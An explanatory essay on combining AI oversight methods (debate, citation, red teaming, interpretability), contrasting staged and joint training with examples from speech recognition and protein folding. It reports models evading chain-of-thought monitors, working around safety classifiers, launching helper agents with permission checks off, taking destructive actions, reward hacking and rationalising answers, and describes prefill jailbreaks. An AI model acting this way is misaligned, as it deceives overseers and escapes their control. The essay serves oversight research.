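# When to Integrate Alignment Techniques and When to Keep Them Apart

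## The four oversight methods and the degrees of joining them

Alignment techniques are methods for making AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. Some are oversight methods, which help people judge or correct an AI system's behaviour, including behaviour they cannot easily check themselves. Four such methods are debate, citation, red teaming and interpretability. Researchers can develop each one separately or design several as a single system, and the choice affects how well the result works and how easily anyone can tell why it fails.

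### Why capable models are hard to oversee

People misjudge work that is too difficult for them or too long to read. In March 2025 the AI developer OpenAI gave the example of 10,000 or more lines of complex code written by a programmer more skilled than the reviewer, and called a manual review impractical if not impossible. Having other AI models do the review doesn't solve the problem, because they can also misjudge the work. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade security analyses that other models had written, and gave the jury the code and a reference answer. One analysis blamed a memory overflow on null characters inside a string. This is wrong because the C functions that measure a string and the ones that copy it all stop at the same null character, so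 the program sets aside enough space. The jury unanimously accepted the analysis, but the human reviewers rejected it. Of the 34 analyses in the test that people had found incorrect, the jury labeled only 4 "incorrect". People did better, though two human annotators agreed with each other only moderately.

A model's reasoning can also stay hidden. Many current models write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a person or a second model can read it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which that text can misrepresent the computation behind the answer. The model may reach an answer first and write a justification afterwards. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, while the words reflect none of it. Or it may encode its real reasoning in word choices and orderings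 that look like ordinary prose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports no evidence of such encoded reasoning, but it does report that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try.

Other failures are too rare to turn up in normal use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a safety report published with the model, describes cases where the model worked around safety classifiers or started helper agents with their permission checks switched off. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. At that rate, a tester who reads 1,000 ordinary completions has less than a one-in-ten chance of seeing one.

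### What each method takes in and puts out

In debate, AI systems argue against each other, or criticise each other's answers, before a judge, who is the person or model whose verdict serves as the score or training signal. The input is a question with one or more proposed answers, and the output is a transcript and a verdict. In the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model writes a program for a competitive-programming problem. A critic then agrees or disagrees, and may name an input on which the program fails. A weaker model reads the exchange and decides whether the program is right. The researchers check its verdicts against test cases, which supply the ground truth, meaning the correct answer known independently of the method under test.

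Citation requires a model to back its claims with quoted or linked evidence that a reader can check. Given a question and a body of text, the model returns an answer with passages attached. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) presents an early system, GopherCite. A program confirms that each quotation appears word for word in its source, and human raters judge whether the quotation supports the answer, which string comparison cannot establish. GopherCite can also decline to answer when its confidence is low.

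Red teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a model behave badly. It starts with a model and a description of bad behaviour, and it produces a collection of inputs that cause that behaviour. In a "prefill" attack, for example, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, as though the model had already agreed to help. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that when Mistral 7B, a small open model, was attacked this way with a set of harmful requests, its replies scored 0.77 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Successful attacks can also be used to test other models. OpenAI keeps the jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safety training) from earlier rounds of testing and reruns them against each new model, alongside new attacks from automated red-teaming systems.

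Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to learn what it represents and why it acts. Researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers as it runs, and infer what they encode. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. A linear probe computes a score *z* = *w*·*h* + *b*, where *h* is the vector of activations at one point in the text, and researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* to labelled examples. A positive score flags the property the probe was trained to detect, such as harmfulness or dishonesty. Researchers also use other analyses to study motive. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that its internals indicated an awareness that the actions were transgressive. Researchers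 could not have told from the actions alone whether the model had this awareness or had simply made a mistake.

Li and colleagues trained probes to detect from a model's activations whether its security analysis contained a given step of reasoning, but classifiers that read only the text did about as well. A probe may therefore detect only the words the model has just processed, rather than how it reached its answer. Intervention gave somewhat better evidence. When the researchers neutralised the direction in activation space that one probe had found, the model changed its verdict on 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions.

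Developers can use all four methods to examine a finished model, and can also use the resulting verdicts to help train one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's outputs, developers usually fit a reward model that predicts those ratings, and training then adjusts the model towards outputs that score well. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces the human raters with a judge model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems in this way. A weaker judge voted eight times on each solution, and the share of favourable votes was the reward.

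In their baseline run, which used a single model and no critic, the reward rose during training while the answers became less accurate. This is reward hacking, a common danger in which a model raises its score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task. The researchers could detect it only because they had the correct answers and kept them out of training. On a task without such answers, a developer would have seen the reward rise and had no way to know when to stop training.

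### Three meanings of "kept apart"

Arguments about separate and joint development are easily confused because two methods can be separate in three senses. Different research teams can work on them. They can be separate components of the running system, meaning parts that engineers can build, test and replace individually. Components exchange information through an interface, the fixed form in which one passes it to another. The methods can also be separate in training, meaning that neither method's score affects how the other is trained.

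A pipeline joins separately trained components by running them in sequence. Joint training, also called end-to-end training, goes further by training several components together on one final objective.

Chain-of-thought monitoring can be joined to a model in some senses and kept separate in others. A single company may build both the model and the monitor, and the monitor reads the model's reasoning while the model works, so the two are joined in organisation and operation. But OpenAI found that strong supervision applied directly to the chain of thought can teach a model to hide its intent while it continues to misbehave. A developer that takes this finding seriously keeps the monitor's score out of the model's training.

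*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses the reverse arrangement. A probe's score shapes the model throughout training, and the finished model then answers questions without the probe. Whether the project "combines" interpretability with training therefore depends on which stage is meant.

### A scale of coupling

Coupling is the degree to which one method's working depends on another's. Five steps cover most of the arrangements that researchers have tried or proposed:

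1. Researchers study one method alone.
2. Several methods run side by side, and someone pools their verdicts.
3. One method's output feeds another through a fixed interface.
4. One method's verdict becomes a training reward.
5. All the methods train together on one objective.

The scale does not cover teams. Steps 2 and 3 join methods during operation, while steps 4 and 5 join them during training. Higher steps are not necessarily better.

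Elasky and colleagues worked at step 1, comparing debate with a baseline in which the same model defends its answer and no critic replies, so any difference comes from the critic. Debate raised the judge's macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points on three of five pairings of models and had no measurable effect on the other two. Even at step 1, the judge is part of the method, so a result for debate applies to debate with a particular judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that, in one setting with questions about scientific and technological discoveries, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as judge from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

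Step 2 is roughly what a developer does before a release. In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic presents an automated audit of behaviour, external red teaming and analyses of the model's internals, and rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" previously. The rating is a written judgement, and Anthropic attributes the change to its increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Pooling can also follow a formula. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had several people judge each question after reading a debate. Weighting each vote by the voter's stated confidence raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Those votes all came through one method, so the gain doesn't show how well a debate verdict and a probe score would work together.

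The same experiment illustrates step 3 because its debaters used checked quotations. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and argued for rival answers to a question about it. The judge could not see the story. When a debater put a passage in quotation tags, a simple tool searched the story for it and marked it as verified if it matched directly and unverified otherwise. The researchers instructed the judge to trust only verified quotations. This mark is the only interface between citation and debate. It shows whether the quoted words are in the story, but not whether the debater has taken them out of context or left out a passage that proves the opposite.

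In a debate, the opponent's job is to supply what a checked quotation leaves out. In the comparison condition, consultancy, one model argued for one answer with the same quotation tool and no opponent. A model assigned the wrong answer could often quote selectively, and judges struggled to extract the passages it was avoiding. Human judges were right 78% of the time with a consultant and 88% with a debate, while model judges were right 54% and 76% of the time. Both conditions had checked quotations, so these gaps measure the effect of adding an opponent, not the effect of citation on debate. Debates most often went wrong in their use of citation. In 67% of the debates that human judges decided incorrectly, the debater arguing for the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly.

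The main experiments belong at step 3 because they changed no model's parameters. Khan and colleagues did strengthen their debaters, by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. This favours arguments that a judge is likely to approve, but it doesn't change the debater, so the effect doesn't carry over to later debates. If the judge's verdicts were the reward in training, the same debate would belong at step 4.

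GopherCite was at step 4 in 2022, when its makers used human ratings of support as a target for reinforcement learning. The debate training of Kenton and colleagues is also at step 4, since it trains a solver and a critic simultaneously, with opposing rewards and a fixed judge. Work with probes shows how much the details matter at this end of the scale. When researchers trained models to lower the score of a frozen probe for harmfulness, the models' activations soon shifted to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, but the models kept giving harmful replies. When the researchers refitted the probe after every model update, harmful replies became much rarer, although the new behaviour was not always what one would expect of a safe model. For example, one model, when asked for a bomb-making tutorial, treated "bomb" as a cooking term and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

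Refitting the probe moves the arrangement closer to step 5 but does not reach it, because there are still two objectives. The probe learns to classify labelled examples while the model learns to lower the probe's score. Full joint training of a debate with quotations would train the debaters, a learned quotation checker and the judge together to make the final verdict accurate. That requires ground truth, or a trusted substitute for it, during training, and oversight research exists largely for tasks where nobody has it.

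### When separate work is natural

Whether to stop at a low step depends on how strongly the parts affect one another. The social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) supplied the standard way to think about this in *The Architecture of Complexity*. He called a system nearly decomposable when the links between its parts are weak, but not negligible, compared with the links within each part.

Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after several hours the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, while the rooms still differ. After several days the temperature is almost uniform throughout the building. Simon wrote the heat flow as a matrix whose entry *r<sub>ij</sub>* is the rate at which heat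 passes from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* for each degree of difference between them. With the cubicles grouped by room, the large entries all fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and no entry outside the blocks exceeds a small number ε.

In systems of this kind, each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Once the temperature within a room has evened out, for example, one thermometer reading describes the room well enough to work out its effect on the rest of the building. Simon saw the same pattern in organisations, where two employees of one department generally interact more than two employees of different departments. He also noted that very few conceivable systems meet this condition, although it is common in nature, so researchers cannot assume that it holds.

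The quotation tool meets it easily. Whether a string of words occurs in a story does not depend on who quotes it or how persuasive they are, and, as with the thermometer, the judge needs only the tool's output, the verified mark. One engineer could write the tool while another improved the debaters, and neither would have to redo much when the other finished.

Training can turn a weak link into a strong one. A probe that accurately separates harmful from harmless replies when first fitted can stop doing so once a model trains against it, because the training rewards any reply that lowers the score, including harmful replies that the probe misses. Testing the probe separately beforehand measures its short-run behavior and gives little warning of this. The model can also adapt to particular errors in the probe while the probe's average accuracy on old examples still looks fine, so the long-run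 dependence is not merely aggregate in Simon's sense.

Links can be strong without any training. On the two pairings where debate gave no benefit, Elasky and colleagues found that the rate at which the judge checked answers fell by tens of percentage points once a critic joined the exchange. The judge tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of verifying it. Anyone who had tested that judge alone would have overestimated how often it would check answers in a debate.

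## The argument that no oversight method is enough alone

In 2022 a team at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind argued that no single kind of oversight would be sufficient. The team divided its own plan into three parts. The first is help for supervisors: models explain themselves, cite evidence and argue against their own wrong answers. The second is making those explanations match the reasoning that actually produced the behaviour, either through interpretability or by having the model reason in the open. The third is red teaming. The argument for needing all three has four premises:

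- Help without faithful explanations may give supervisors only a rationalisation, written to justify an answer the model had already settled on.
- Faithful explanations without help may be too large for anyone to read.
- Help and faithful explanations, without red teaming, will miss rare failures.
- Red teaming needs the other two parts to define what a failure is.

Each premise holds in some cases, but all four are narrower than they sound.

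### Explanations that rationalise

An explanation of a model's answer is faithful if it correctly describes which factors caused the answer and how. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a small example of an unfaithful one. Researchers traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the rough size of the sum, while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described the standard method taught in school, carrying the 1. When they gave it a harder problem with a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

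Supervisors can easily miss when a model justifies an answer it has already fixed, which *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls post-hoc reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put an answer into the prompt. When the models used that answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

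Tests with planted hints can overstate the problem, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge. A more serious objection is that a supervisor often doesn't need to know the model's true reason. The sum of 36 and 59 is 95 however the model found it, and a quotation that proves a claim still proves it if the model reached the claim some other way. GopherCite's developers, who built the citation system introduced above, did not try to ensure that the quoted evidence was the model's real reason for answering.

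Rationalisation is harmful when people use a model's explanation to find a fault or predict what the model will do next. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the report would look for the wrong fault. This kind of reliance is common. Barez and colleagues used a model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and it classified 21.7% as making a central claim that depends on written reasoning accurately describing a model's computation. The first premise is therefore strong for questions about motive and future behaviour, but weak for claims that a reader can check directly.

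### Explanations too large to read

DeepMind's team expected that a complete record of a model's reasoning might run to terabytes even after compression. Anthropic reported that people already needed a few hours to understand the circuits, or computational pathways, that its 2025 method found for prompts of only tens of words, and the method captured only a fraction of the computation.

A newer tool weakens this premise by turning activations into short passages of English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation *h* and writes a description of it. The other reconstructs the activation from the description alone, producing *ĥ*. Training reduces the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², so the first copy gets less reward when its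 description leaves out what the activation encodes. The trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The descriptions have been useful in practice. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. That clue led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

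The descriptions can be readable but false, because the training objective rewards reconstruction rather than accuracy. They sometimes include details that appear nowhere in the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read them for recurring themes and check the conclusions by other means. The descriptions' length is also still a problem. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the tool writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. At 200 tokens each, reading one activation per token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce two million tokens. A person or another model still has to choose which passages to read and test whether they are right. So the second premise still holds, though the help it calls for can come from within interpretability and need not be debate.

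### Failures too rare to meet by chance

A judge cannot evaluate a reply that the model never produced during testing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ordinary testing can miss. The researchers gave five models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

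Larger and more realistic tests help, but they are still limited in measuring rare behaviours. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often behaviours occur under realistic prompts, becomes imprecise when a behaviour is rare enough.

Red teaming is one remedy among several, though. Angell and colleagues kept each request fixed and changed the model instead. They used activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations, to create an unsafe version that gave harmful replies more often. They then drew *k* replies *x<sub>i</sub>* from the unsafe version and corrected for the change:

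estimated risk = (1/*k*) Σ [*p*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) / *q*(*x<sub>i</sub>*)] · *y<sub>i</sub>*

*p* is the probability that the original model gives the reply, *q* is the probability that the unsafe version gives it, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to give a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as one thousandth of a reply. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It uses an interpretability technique to find rare failures without searching for new inputs.

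Developers can also forecast rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a bad behaviour, then extrapolated from the highest of those probabilities to as many as 1,000 times more queries. Another option is to monitor a model in use. Anthropic monitored its own internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1 and found the rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers, but this kind of monitoring catches a failure only after it has happened.

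None of these alternatives makes a search over inputs unnecessary. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another. The third premise establishes that oversight needs some method aimed specifically at rare failures.

### What counts as a failure

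In the formula above, *y<sub>i</sub>* comes from a judge model, which scored each reply from 0 to 1. Angell and colleagues counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. If the judge mislabels replies, drawing more samples only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Red teaming has the same weakness, which is why DeepMind's team thought it depended on the other two parts.

Written rules can often work without either. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue system built on 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice." Each participant saw one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it in conversation, and then judged whether it had. Specific rules also made people's judgements more consistent. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, raters' agreement was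 0.53 for specific harm rules and 0.37 for a single general rule against harmful statements.

Rules leave gaps, and an agreement of 0.53 is only moderate. When participants tried to break the general rule instead, at least 19 of 566 conversations revealed harms that no specific rule covered. Glaese and colleagues also limited their methods to harms that raters could detect without significant help. A rater who cannot tell whether a long proof or program is correct cannot apply a rule against false statements to it, and applying a rule against deception requires some evidence of what the model represents internally. The fourth premise is therefore true only of some failures, the ones people cannot detect for themselves, and many failures are not of that kind.

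### What citation achieved alone

DeepMind had tried one of these methods more or less by itself earlier in 2022. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that answered questions using passages from Google Search. People rated an answer "plausible" if it was a reasonable reply, and "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The best versions met both standards on 80% of a set of short factual questions and 67% of a set that called for explanations. Reference answers and evidence prepared by people scored 83.5% on the short questions.

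When GopherCite declined to answer the roughly 30% of questions on which its reward model scored its answers lowest, its results on the rest rose to about 90% and 80%.

But a supported answer may be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but 22.2% both truthful and informative. GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them, and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

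Such errors come partly from requiring the model to quote a source. Few web pages state that an energy drink does not cause wings to grow, so the model has nothing to support the true answer. Quotations can also mislead when a model cites one study and omits several failed replications, or when it quotes an unreliable source. Some true claims, such as that no US president was ever an AI researcher, have no short quotation to support them.

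The GopherCite paper suggests that other oversight methods could address the system's weaknesses, though its experiments did not test them. A debate opponent could respond to selective quotations and look for counterexamples to negative claims, which would stand if it found none. Red teaming could supply training examples for unusual cases such as slogans and fiction.

### Sparrow, an early combination

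Sparrow, which followed in September 2022, combined citation and red teaming with written rules. It used a 70-billion-parameter model that could reply directly or write a search query and reply from the result. Raters chose between possible replies and judged whether the evidence supported them, while other participants tried to make the system break rules. The developers fitted one reward model to the preferences and another to the judgements of whether rules were broken, and trained Sparrow to score well on both. At each turn, Sparrow generated four replies without evidence and four with it, and showed the one with the best combined score.

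People judged 78% of Sparrow's answers with evidence to be plausible and supported by that evidence. When they tried to make it break a rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. In a smaller check of ordinary conversations, the researchers rated around 80% of its answers true or mostly true, but warned that anyone looking for errors would easily find them.

How much each ingredient contributed is only partly known. Choosing among eight replies accounted for some of the result, since the original model, with a prompt but no further training, gave plausible and supported replies 71% of the time when it also chose among eight. A separate experiment varied the training data and the rewards. Training on preferences alone made replies more popular but increased rule-breaking. Adding either red-teaming conversations or the rule reward reduced the violations, and adding both reduced them most.

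Glaese and colleagues ran that comparison without evidence. To separate the effects of evidence, red-team data and rule rewards, they would have needed results for all eight on-and-off combinations, but they published four. Sparrow answered trivia questions more accurately with evidence than without it, but that doesn't show how citing evidence affects rule-breaking.

Combining methods may sometimes make matters worse. Sparrow was no better than its baselines at resisting attempts to get medical advice or stereotypes from it. The researchers suspected that this was partly because its searches returned convincing pages supporting the forbidden reply, and partly because they had collected less training data for those rules. If the first explanation is right, search made Sparrow more accurate but also helped it break rules.

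Sparrow is also an incomplete test of DeepMind's argument, since it used neither debate nor interpretability. Its developers proposed adding debate later. They described their goal as correctness rather than honesty, and expected honesty to require interpretability or some other way to find out what a model knows.

### Whether facts repair a debate

If debate can expose misleading quotations, citation might also strengthen debate, because debaters who must stick to the record shouldn't be able to win by inventing evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested human judges in debates with such a requirement in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They used four detective stories with known culprits and had AI debaters accuse either the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers gave both debaters the whole story and told them to interpret its evidence without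 making up facts.

The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias. Each rewrite used early information as an anchor for what followed, included logical fallacies, added technical jargon or made the arguments longer. The manipulations favoured the true accusation in half of these debates and the false one in the rest. Each of 369 people judged a single debate, and the manipulations moved verdicts towards the side they favoured by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to establish an effect for any single technique.

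Keeping debaters to the facts therefore does not by itself make the verdict reliable. It prevents them from inventing evidence, but they can still sway a judge by how they select, order and phrase true statements, and by what they infer from them. Judges were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%).

Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away from it, so the 8.6 points are not an estimate for ordinary debates. They also told the debaters which tricks to use, so the experiment does not show that training would produce those tricks. Because every debate was under the same factual restriction, the results cannot show how much worse judges would do without it.

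People who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for those who gave other reasons. This may be only because more careful readers are more likely to mention such evidence. If directing attention to it does help, judges need a better procedure, such as a checklist, which none of DeepMind's three parts includes. The experiment was roughly a form of red teaming for human judges, since it searched for inputs that lead them to bad verdicts. A team working on debate could use the same approach to find judges' weaknesses before training anything on their verdicts.

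### Needed together in use, or in research?

Even if all four premises are true, it does not follow that researchers must develop the parts together, because the premises describe what a supervisor needs when overseeing a model. A car needs both brakes and headlights, but engineers can design and test most of each without the other. DeepMind itself ran a second alignment team that pursued many small, separate projects.

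The best reply is that a method perfected alone may not fit the system it later has to join. GopherCite was always intended to become part of a dialogue or a debate, but it was built to answer one question at a time, and it did not carry over to conversations with follow-up questions. It also selected its quotations from long documents. Sparrow had to fit an entire conversation into the limited text that a model can take in at once, so it dropped that feature and used a single fragment of up to 500 characters around a search result. The loss would matter in a debate, because an opponent needs the surrounding text to show that a quotation is out of context.

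Interpretability offers a similar case. Anthropic describes the output of its earlier tools as complex objects that trained researchers had to interpret. It gave AI auditors a newer tool, whose output is in English, and asked them to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. Without access to the model's training data, the auditors succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Auditors without the tool succeeded in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools. The newer tool may also extract more information, so its use of English may not explain the whole difference.

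However, the harm from a poor fit can be small. Sparrow reused GopherCite's questions to raters, part of its training data, and its method for teaching a reward model to recognise when evidence supports an answer. On GopherCite's test, a version of Sparrow that always searched scored 54% against GopherCite's 59%, a difference well within the margin of error. GopherCite's developers could also have tried follow-up questions early without building Sparrow's rules or its red teaming. This supports settling the interface early and testing a method in the setting where people will use it, and one team can do most of this alone.

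The reply is stronger where no stable interface exists, as when a model is trained against a probe. Even if two teams agreed on every detail of the probe's output, they would have to run the training to learn whether the probe still worked.

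## Fields where joint training replaced pipelines

Researchers have rarely trained several oversight methods as one system, so most of the evidence on whether joint training's benefits outweigh its drawbacks comes from other parts of machine learning. Speech recognition and protein-structure prediction moved from pipelines to joint training. Self-driving cars are moving the same way, though less completely.

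### Why pipelines lose accuracy

One reason is that errors accumulate. Suppose a pipeline has three stages, each right 95% of the time, and the final result is right only when all three are. If the stages fail independently, the pipeline is right 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time. With ten such stages, it would be right about 60% of the time. If instead all three stages failed on exactly the same cases, the pipeline would still be right 95% of the time, and if no two ever failed together, it would be right 85% of the time.

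Interfaces between components also discard information. A self-driving car's perception component might send the planner only a box with a position and a speed for each pedestrian. The camera image may have shown that a pedestrian was looking at a phone, but the planner can't use that because the interface has no place for it.

Finally, engineers have to give each component a separate goal that is only a proxy for the goal of the whole system. If they train a perception component to detect as many objects as possible, a parked car behind a fence counts as much as a child at the kerb, even though only the child affects how the car should drive in the next few seconds.

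Joint training addresses all three problems by tracing the final error back through the system. Take a system with two parts. The first, whose parameters are θ<sub>1</sub>, turns an input into an intermediate result *y*, and the second turns *y* into an answer with a final error *L*. The chain rule of calculus gives the effect of the first part's parameters on the final error:

∂*L*/∂θ<sub>1</sub> = (∂*L*/∂*y*) · (∂*y*/∂θ<sub>1</sub>)

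A pipeline lacks the factor ∂*L*/∂*y*, which measures how much a small change in the intermediate result would change the final error. With this factor, joint training can concentrate on the upstream mistakes that increase the final error most. Joint training also determines what *y* contains, whereas in a pipeline an engineer fixes its format in advance. The second part learns from the first part's real output, including its mistakes, and can learn to compensate for some of them.

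The calculation requires that small changes in *y* produce small changes in the answer. It fails if there is a database search or a yes-or-no decision between the two parts, because a small change upstream then either has no effect or changes the result abruptly.

### Speech recognition

A conventional speech recogniser has an acoustic model, which scores how well a recording fits a sequence of speech sounds, and a language model, which scores how plausible a word sequence is as text. A pronunciation dictionary links the two. A search program then looks for the word sequence *C* that maximises *P*(*X*|*C*) · *P*(*C*), where *X* is the recording. In a hybrid system, a neural network supplies the acoustic scores and an older statistical model, the hidden Markov model, handles timing. A jointly trained recogniser uses one network to estimate *P*(*C*|*X*) directly, and learns from recordings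 paired with transcripts.

*End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) explains that conventional recognisers typically combine the scores from all their components before choosing any words, so an early mistake need not become final. But the dictionary may list pronunciations that people don't use, and engineers train the components on goals other than the one they care about, which is a low word error rate. This rate is (*S* + *D* + *I*)/*N*, where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of words the recogniser substituted, deleted and inserted, and *N* is the number of words in the correct transcript.

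In 2019 the conventional hybrid approach was still ahead of joint training. *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech* (Lüscher, Beck and colleagues, 2019) compared a system of each kind on LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings. The best hybrid had word error rates of 2.3% on the clean test recordings and 5.0% on the harder ones. It made over 15% fewer errors than the jointly trained system on the clean recordings and over 40% fewer on the harder ones.

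The hybrid's training shows how much a stand-in goal can reduce accuracy. The researchers first trained its neural network to label short slices of audio, using labels from an older and much less accurate recogniser. They then continued training with a goal defined over whole utterances, which is closer to what the word error rate measures. This reduced errors on the clean recordings from 4.4% to 3.8%. Replacing the simple language model with a neural one reduced them to 2.6%, with the acoustic model unchanged. A team that keeps its pipeline can therefore still correct some of its goals and upgrade one component at a time.

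The hybrid's advantage was much smaller with more training data. When Lüscher and colleagues trained basic versions of both systems on 100 hours of speech, the error rates on clean recordings were 5.8% for the hybrid and 14.7% for the jointly trained system. With a much larger training set, the rates were 4.4% and 4.8%. Only the hybrid had a separate language model in these tests, so the jointly trained system probably did worse at 100 hours partly because it had seen too little English text.

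Jointly trained systems then overtook the hybrids. In their 2023 survey, Prabhavalkar and colleagues put the best published hybrids at around 2.3% and 4.9% on the two LibriSpeech tests, and the best jointly trained systems at 1.8% and 3.7%. On Switchboard, a collection of spontaneous conversations, the best results from 300 hours of training data were 6.6% for a hybrid and 5.4% for a jointly trained system.

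Joint training is only part of the reason for this. Prabhavalkar and colleagues trace a large improvement in mid-2019 to SpecAugment, which alters training recordings to give a model more varied examples, and later improvements to new network designs. In 2021 further gains came from large amounts of speech without transcripts, such as one 60,000-hour set. SpecAugment also improves hybrids. The figures also compare different laboratories' best systems, which differed in much more than how their parts were trained.

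Joint training also had practical advantages. A single network can need less memory and simpler software, which matters on a phone. Google launched its first jointly trained recogniser for live speech on the Pixel 4 in 2019, and by 2021 the Pixel 6 version was significantly better than an 80-gigabyte model in Google's data centres. Commercial systems elsewhere were slower to change, and in 2023 Prabhavalkar and colleagues noted that joint training was not yet as dominant in commercial use as in research. Researchers also still study hybrids. *A Comparative Analysis on ASR System Combination* (2025) covers one alongside three types of jointly trained model.

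### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the sequence. Much of the evidence comes from evolution, because when two positions in the chain touch, a mutation at one often accompanies a mutation at the other. Prediction programs therefore collect the sequences of related proteins, line them up in a table called an alignment, and look for positions that vary together.

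DeepMind's first AlphaFold was a pipeline. It competed in 2018 in CASP, a blind contest whose organisers hold back structures that laboratories have recently determined, and according to Senior and colleagues (2020) it joined 97 other groups. A neural network predicted how far apart each pair of amino acids was likely to be, and a separate optimiser then searched for a shape that fitted. Leaving out some corrections, the optimiser minimised

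*V*(*x*) = −Σ log *p<sub>ij</sub>*(*d<sub>ij</sub>*(*x*))

where *d<sub>ij</sub>*(*x*) is the distance between amino acids *i* and *j* in a candidate shape *x*, and *p<sub>ij</sub>* is the probability that the network gave to that distance. AlphaFold came first in the contest. As *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies* reports, it produced high-accuracy structures for 24 of the 43 protein domains that had no similar known structure to copy from.

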